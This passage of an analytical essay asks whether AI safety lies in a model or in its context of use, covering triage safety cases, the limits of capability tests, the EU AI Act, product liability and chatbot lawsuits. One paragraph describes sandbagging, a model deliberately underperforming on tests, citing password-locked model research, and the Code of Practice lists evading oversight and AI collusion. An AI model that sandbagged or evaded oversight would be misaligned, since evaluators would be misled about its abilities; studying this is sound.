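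With the case written down, the second clinic can see that its missing rounds are a problem, and the first clinic can see what to monitor. If the first clinic's nurses come to trust the assistant and start to skip their rounds, the second premise becomes false there too. The managers could count how often a nurse moves a patient out of the routine queue. If the count fell to zero, they would have a reason to check whether nurses were still looking at the patients.

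The multiplication also assumes that the assistant's mistakes and the nurse's are unrelated. A man who plays down his symptoms may mislead both, and if many of the wrongly rated patients are like him, the nurse will miss more than 5% of them. The managers could have got the 95% figure by testing with actors who looked obviously ill.

The limit of one in 10,000 also needs a justification. For many AI systems, nobody has established an acceptable rate, so developers argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. *A Structured Approach* points out that the older system often never went through a formal safety assessment. If the clinic's nurses had made more mistakes without the assistant, that would be a reason to use it, but it wouldn't show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

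Outsiders also have trouble checking a safety case, because the people who know the system best usually work for the company that made it. Aviation has had this problem for decades. Downer reports that the FAA appoints manufacturers' engineers to do much of its checking. In 1980 there were about three of these appointees for every FAA employee working on certification, and by 1992 there were 11. He concludes that in practice the regulator judges which engineers to trust more than it judges the aircraft. This worked fairly well in aviation, which had a long record to check that trust against, but AI companies are asking for similar trust with a much shorter record.

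### Can a test set an upper limit on harm?

Someone who thinks safety lies in the model can reply that most of these difficulties concern what a model tends to do, and that a test of what it *can* do might still set an upper limit on the harm. If a model can't write a working attack on a hospital's computers even with every possible advantage, no user will get one from it, and nobody needs to predict who the users will be.

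This is a good reply, but success in such a test is more informative than failure. A model that writes a working attack in the laboratory is able to write one, however artificial the setting, but a model that fails may only have lacked something a later user will supply.

A model's failure in a test shows a real limit on what it can do only if the testers gave it at least as much help as anyone will give it later. That help includes tools, time, further training, documents such as the abstracts in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, and other agents to work with, as in the Hugging Face attack.

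A test can also miss an ability if the model doesn't try to succeed. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Testers can make sandbagging harder by training the model on the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. This is encouraging, but a capable model that was hiding an ability for its own reasons might resist such training better than these models did.

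Finally, the test must use a task that the harm requires. A model that can't write computer attacks could still encourage a teenager's despair. Testing the upper limit of a model's abilities is little use against harms like this, because any chatbot that can hold a conversation is capable of them.

These conditions are easiest to meet when a closed model with fixed tools fails the tests by a wide margin. If it can't do even the simpler steps of a dangerous task after the testers have trained it and given it expert help, a user with less help is very unlikely to get further with it. This finding is less secure for a model with published weights, and holds for less time, because outsiders can add tools and training that didn't exist when the testers finished.

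The argument also stops working once a model passes the test. OpenAI can't claim that GPT-6 Astra is unable to carry out serious computer attacks, because it has placed the model at OpenAI's critical level for them. It has to rely instead on how Astra tends to behave, on filters and on checks on who uses it. The evidence for these depends much more on whether the tests resemble use.

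## Where the law places safety

Legislators have to act before tests can show exactly how safe a model is. They must decide who owes a duty, what triggers it and when it begins, and these choices imply a view of whether safety comes from a model's training or its use. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines both views. Its rules for high-risk systems depend mainly on what a system is for, while its strictest rules for general-purpose models depend on what the model can do.

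### Purpose and capability

The Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. The list, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients. A company could therefore use the same model weights to build a high-risk product for a hospital and a lightly regulated one for a marketing firm. General chatbots aren't on the list, so they aren't high-risk merely because lonely teenagers confide in them, though other parts of the Act still apply.

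An AI system's *intended purpose* is the use intended by its provider, usually the company that puts it on the market. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, this includes the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's documentation. If a hospital turns a supplier's note-taking assistant into an emergency triage system, the hospital can become the provider in law and take on the provider's duties.

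Under amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must then tell the new provider about the system's known limitations and failures. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the documentation may therefore let a developer avoid explaining faults it knows about. Another rule narrows this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement on information and access with the supplier of any model inside it.

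AI in a regulated product can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its stated purpose isn't safety. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of software that saves energy in a household gas appliance. The software may be a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to classify, so the Act bases its rules on the model itself. Stricter duties apply if the model poses *systemic risk*, a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In 2024 that much training cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

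By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each training token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered biology data needed about 2.3 × 10^22, less than 1/400 of the threshold.

Computation is a crude measure of danger because it ignores what the model learned. Two models trained with the same computation get the same presumption, even if one had no virology in its training data. But developers can calculate the amount of computation without testing the model or knowing who will use it, which is an advantage over the capability thresholds they set for themselves. A provider can contest the presumption only with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's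 Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so pointing to careful customers would not be enough.

Even this classification can change while a model's weights stay the same. The Commission says the set of models that qualify may change as the technology advances and society adapts to it. In principle, a model could stop qualifying because hospitals and banks had improved their defences.

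### Sources of risk in the Code of Practice

The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, offers a voluntary way to do this. Providers that follow it must always consider four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

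The Code lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of such risks, including long-term planning and evading human oversight. It also lists ten propensities, such as discriminatory bias and colluding with other AI systems, and 13 other sources, mostly affordances and facts about context. These 13 include the model's access to tools, how the developer releases it, how many people use it, how many attackers have the means and motive to misuse it, and how vulnerable its surroundings are. The last few closely resemble exposure and vulnerability in Zanotti and colleagues' analysis of risk.

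The Code officially covers models, not AI systems, but providers are still expected to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model, since this can affect how well its safeguards work. Providers must test the model with at least as much help as the relevant attackers could give it, and with tools and scaffolds that match those customers are likely to use. These requirements address one of the main reasons a failed test can underestimate what a model can do.

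The Code also uses the word "model" more broadly than engineers usually do. Versions that differ in their tools, further training or safeguards can all count as one model, and a provider generally has to include the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards in its assessment. Under this definition, assessing only Fable 5, which has more safeguards than Mythos 5, wouldn't be enough for Anthropic to establish that the model behind both posed an acceptable risk.

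Listing context as a source of risk doesn't give a provider much information about that context. A company can count its users, but it can't easily learn that the nurses at one clinic have stopped checking the assistant's ratings. The Code also leaves most local harms to other laws. One patient's death would not normally be a systemic risk, but a chatbot that harmed large numbers of teenagers might pose one, because the Code mentions public mental health.

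### When the rules apply

The AI Act's original bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

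| EU rules | What they mainly depend on | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | The model and its capabilities | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on AI for intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | The system's purpose, or a foreseeable outcome without adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
| Revised product liability rules | The safety people are entitled to expect | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
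| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment | Intended purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Its role in the product's safety | 2 August 2028 |

A hospital assistant launched in 2026 may therefore run on a regulated model for more than a year before the high-risk rules take effect, although medical-device law may already cover it. Systems on the market before the high-risk rules take effect will generally be exempt from them until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A clinic that stops its nurse's rounds makes its assistant more dangerous, but this would not bring the assistant under the rules because its design has not changed.

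The new ban on sexual images depends on both purpose and capability. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended to make such images. A provider also breaks it if its system lacks adequate safeguards and the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and repeatable outcome without major modification. An organisation that uses the system breaks the ban only if it is trying to make such images.

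Providers can put the safeguards in the training data, the model's refusals, filters or systems for detecting abuse, as long as the safeguards work well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that a model can't determine whether the person in an intimate image consented. To address this, the regulation's introductory text says that providers of systems intended for such images should include a reliable way to collect and prove consent, so that safeguard has to be outside the model.

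### Foreseeable use and software that learns

The AI Act mostly sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, governs compensation afterwards. The directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm.

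A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and the other products it is likely to work with. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make when their concentration lapses or misuse typical of children. A toy could therefore be defective even if a pharmacist's reference tool with the same model weights is not.

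Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. OpenAI's defence that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT would therefore be harder to sustain under the directive than it appears. A court could consider whether the company should have foreseen that a despairing sixteen-year-old would confide in its chatbot, even if its terms of use forbade this. Raine's parents would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect contributed to his death, although courts can ease the burden of proof when a product is very complex.

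Courts also consider how a product's ability to learn or gain new features after sale affects its safety. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a necessary one, that was under the manufacturer's control. A company keeps this control when it runs its own chatbot but gives up much of it when it publishes the model's weights. Another company that substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control can be liable as a manufacturer.

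The supplier of a defective component, such as an AI model, can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. The supplier can avoid liability if the defect comes from the design of the product around the component. This distinction will be hard to apply to accidents like the loss of Ariane 5, in which the component met its specification.

### A Florida lawsuit and a California law

American courts have begun to apply product law to chatbots too. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a lack of age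 checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia pursue a claim against Google as a component maker.

The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a judge can examine an app's design without first deciding whether the model inside it is safe.

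California's law on frontier developers, known as SB 53, also took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and requires them to report certain serious incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing their plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

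One boy's death falls far below that level, even if a chatbot caused it. A court could examine his case in detail through Garcia's lawsuit, but only after he had died. SB 53 can make a developer consider much larger harms in advance, but it does not compensate families like his.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, found a similar difference between an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights. The bill mainly addressed mass casualties and severe financial damage, while the blueprint covered discrimination and other harms of ordinary use, so a model could be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still selects models by computation. A crude threshold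 is easier to justify in this law because a developer covered unnecessarily mostly faces extra paperwork.

### Who can pass on the blame?

Some people worry that emphasising context lets developers shift blame to others. A developer can call its model a neutral tool, forbid dangerous uses in its terms and leave hospitals or users to face the consequences. OpenAI's response to the Raines' lawsuit resembles this, as does the decision to charge the safety driver after Uber's automated car killed a pedestrian. The AI Act's exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses also makes the worry reasonable.

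The opposite worry is that emphasising the model lets developers escape responsibility for their other decisions. If safety means passing tests of the model, a developer that passes them can claim to have done its part, even though it also decided whom to sell to, what the product would remember and how to advertise it. An essay on risk management for the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that companies could make steady progress on such tests without greatly reducing harm. It recommends that organisations deploying AI assess the risks of particular uses, with help from outside experts.

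The same essay weakens the first worry by pointing out that carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even when a contract forbids it. If context includes the misuse a developer should expect, emphasising context increases the developer's responsibility.

In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) also criticises the AI Act for putting a multinational with lawyers and auditors in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with little capacity for oversight if both use AI for the same purpose. The objection is fair, because a system's purpose doesn't establish whether an organisation can use it safely. Terren's broader claim that the Act focuses mainly on the properties of models fits the rules for general-purpose models better than the rules for high-risk systems.

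The law can hold several parties responsible, which weakens both worries, since they are strongest if blaming one party means excusing another. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer owes an injured person the same amount even if a hospital also made a mistake. The manufacturer can only try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

### A missed heart attack

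Suppose a developer sells an assistant that rates how urgently emergency patients need care. Diabetes can make a heart attack feel like tiredness and nausea instead of chest pain, and the assistant wrongly rates one in 50 of these patients "routine". One hospital used to have a nurse recheck patients rated routine every hour, which caught nine in ten of these mistakes, but it stopped the rechecks to save money. A doctor there who has two minutes for each patient accepts a "routine" rating for a woman with diabetes, and she dies in the waiting room.

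If the hospital sees ten such patients a year, the assistant will make this mistake there about once every five years. Neither the hospital nor the doctor could easily notice a pattern. But if 200 similar hospitals use the assistant, it will make about 40 of these mistakes a year, and the developer could notice them if hospitals reported them.

| | What they could have known | How they could have prevented the death |
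|---|---|---|
| Developer | The assistant often misses heart attacks without chest pain | Improve the model, or flag patients with diabetes for an immediate heart test |
| Hospital | Nobody was rechecking routine patients, and doctors were rushed | Keep the rechecks, or give doctors more time |
| Doctor | Diabetes can hide the usual signs of a heart attack | Question the rating, while other patients wait |

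Blaming only the hospital would leave the same fault at 199 other hospitals. Even if all 200 rechecked their patients, about four people a year would come to harm. It would also be a mistake to blame only the model, because rechecks would probably have saved this woman. If every hospital dropped them, the number harmed would rise from four a year to 40 with no change to the model's weights.

How much blame each party deserves depends on what it knew and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. If the developer had found the fault and kept quiet, it would deserve most of the blame, because the hospital stopped its rechecks without information it needed. If the developer had warned that the assistant was unsafe without hourly rechecks, the hospital would deserve much of the blame. The developer would still deserve some, because it should expect some busy hospitals to drop a check,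 and it could easily have flagged patients with diabetes.

A developer that never tested the assistant on patients with diabetes could truthfully say that it didn't know about the fault. Accepting this as an excuse would reward the developer for not testing. Narayanan and Kapoor feared that developers would likewise avoid looking for evidence of misuse. The doctor had the medical knowledge to question the rating, but the least time and power to change how the department worked. She would deserve more blame if she had ignored a clear warning about this patient.

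The woman's family could claim compensation from the developer under the directive if the assistant was defective and went on the market after 9 December 2026. They might also sue the hospital for negligence under national law. But compensation comes too late for her, and the developer can't learn what is happening in 200 emergency departments from the threat of having to pay it. Once the high-risk rules apply, hospitals will have to report serious incidents to the provider, and the provider will have to monitor how its system performs in use. Until then, the developer may learn about the 40 mistakes only if hospitals choose to report them, unless medical-device law already requires such reports.
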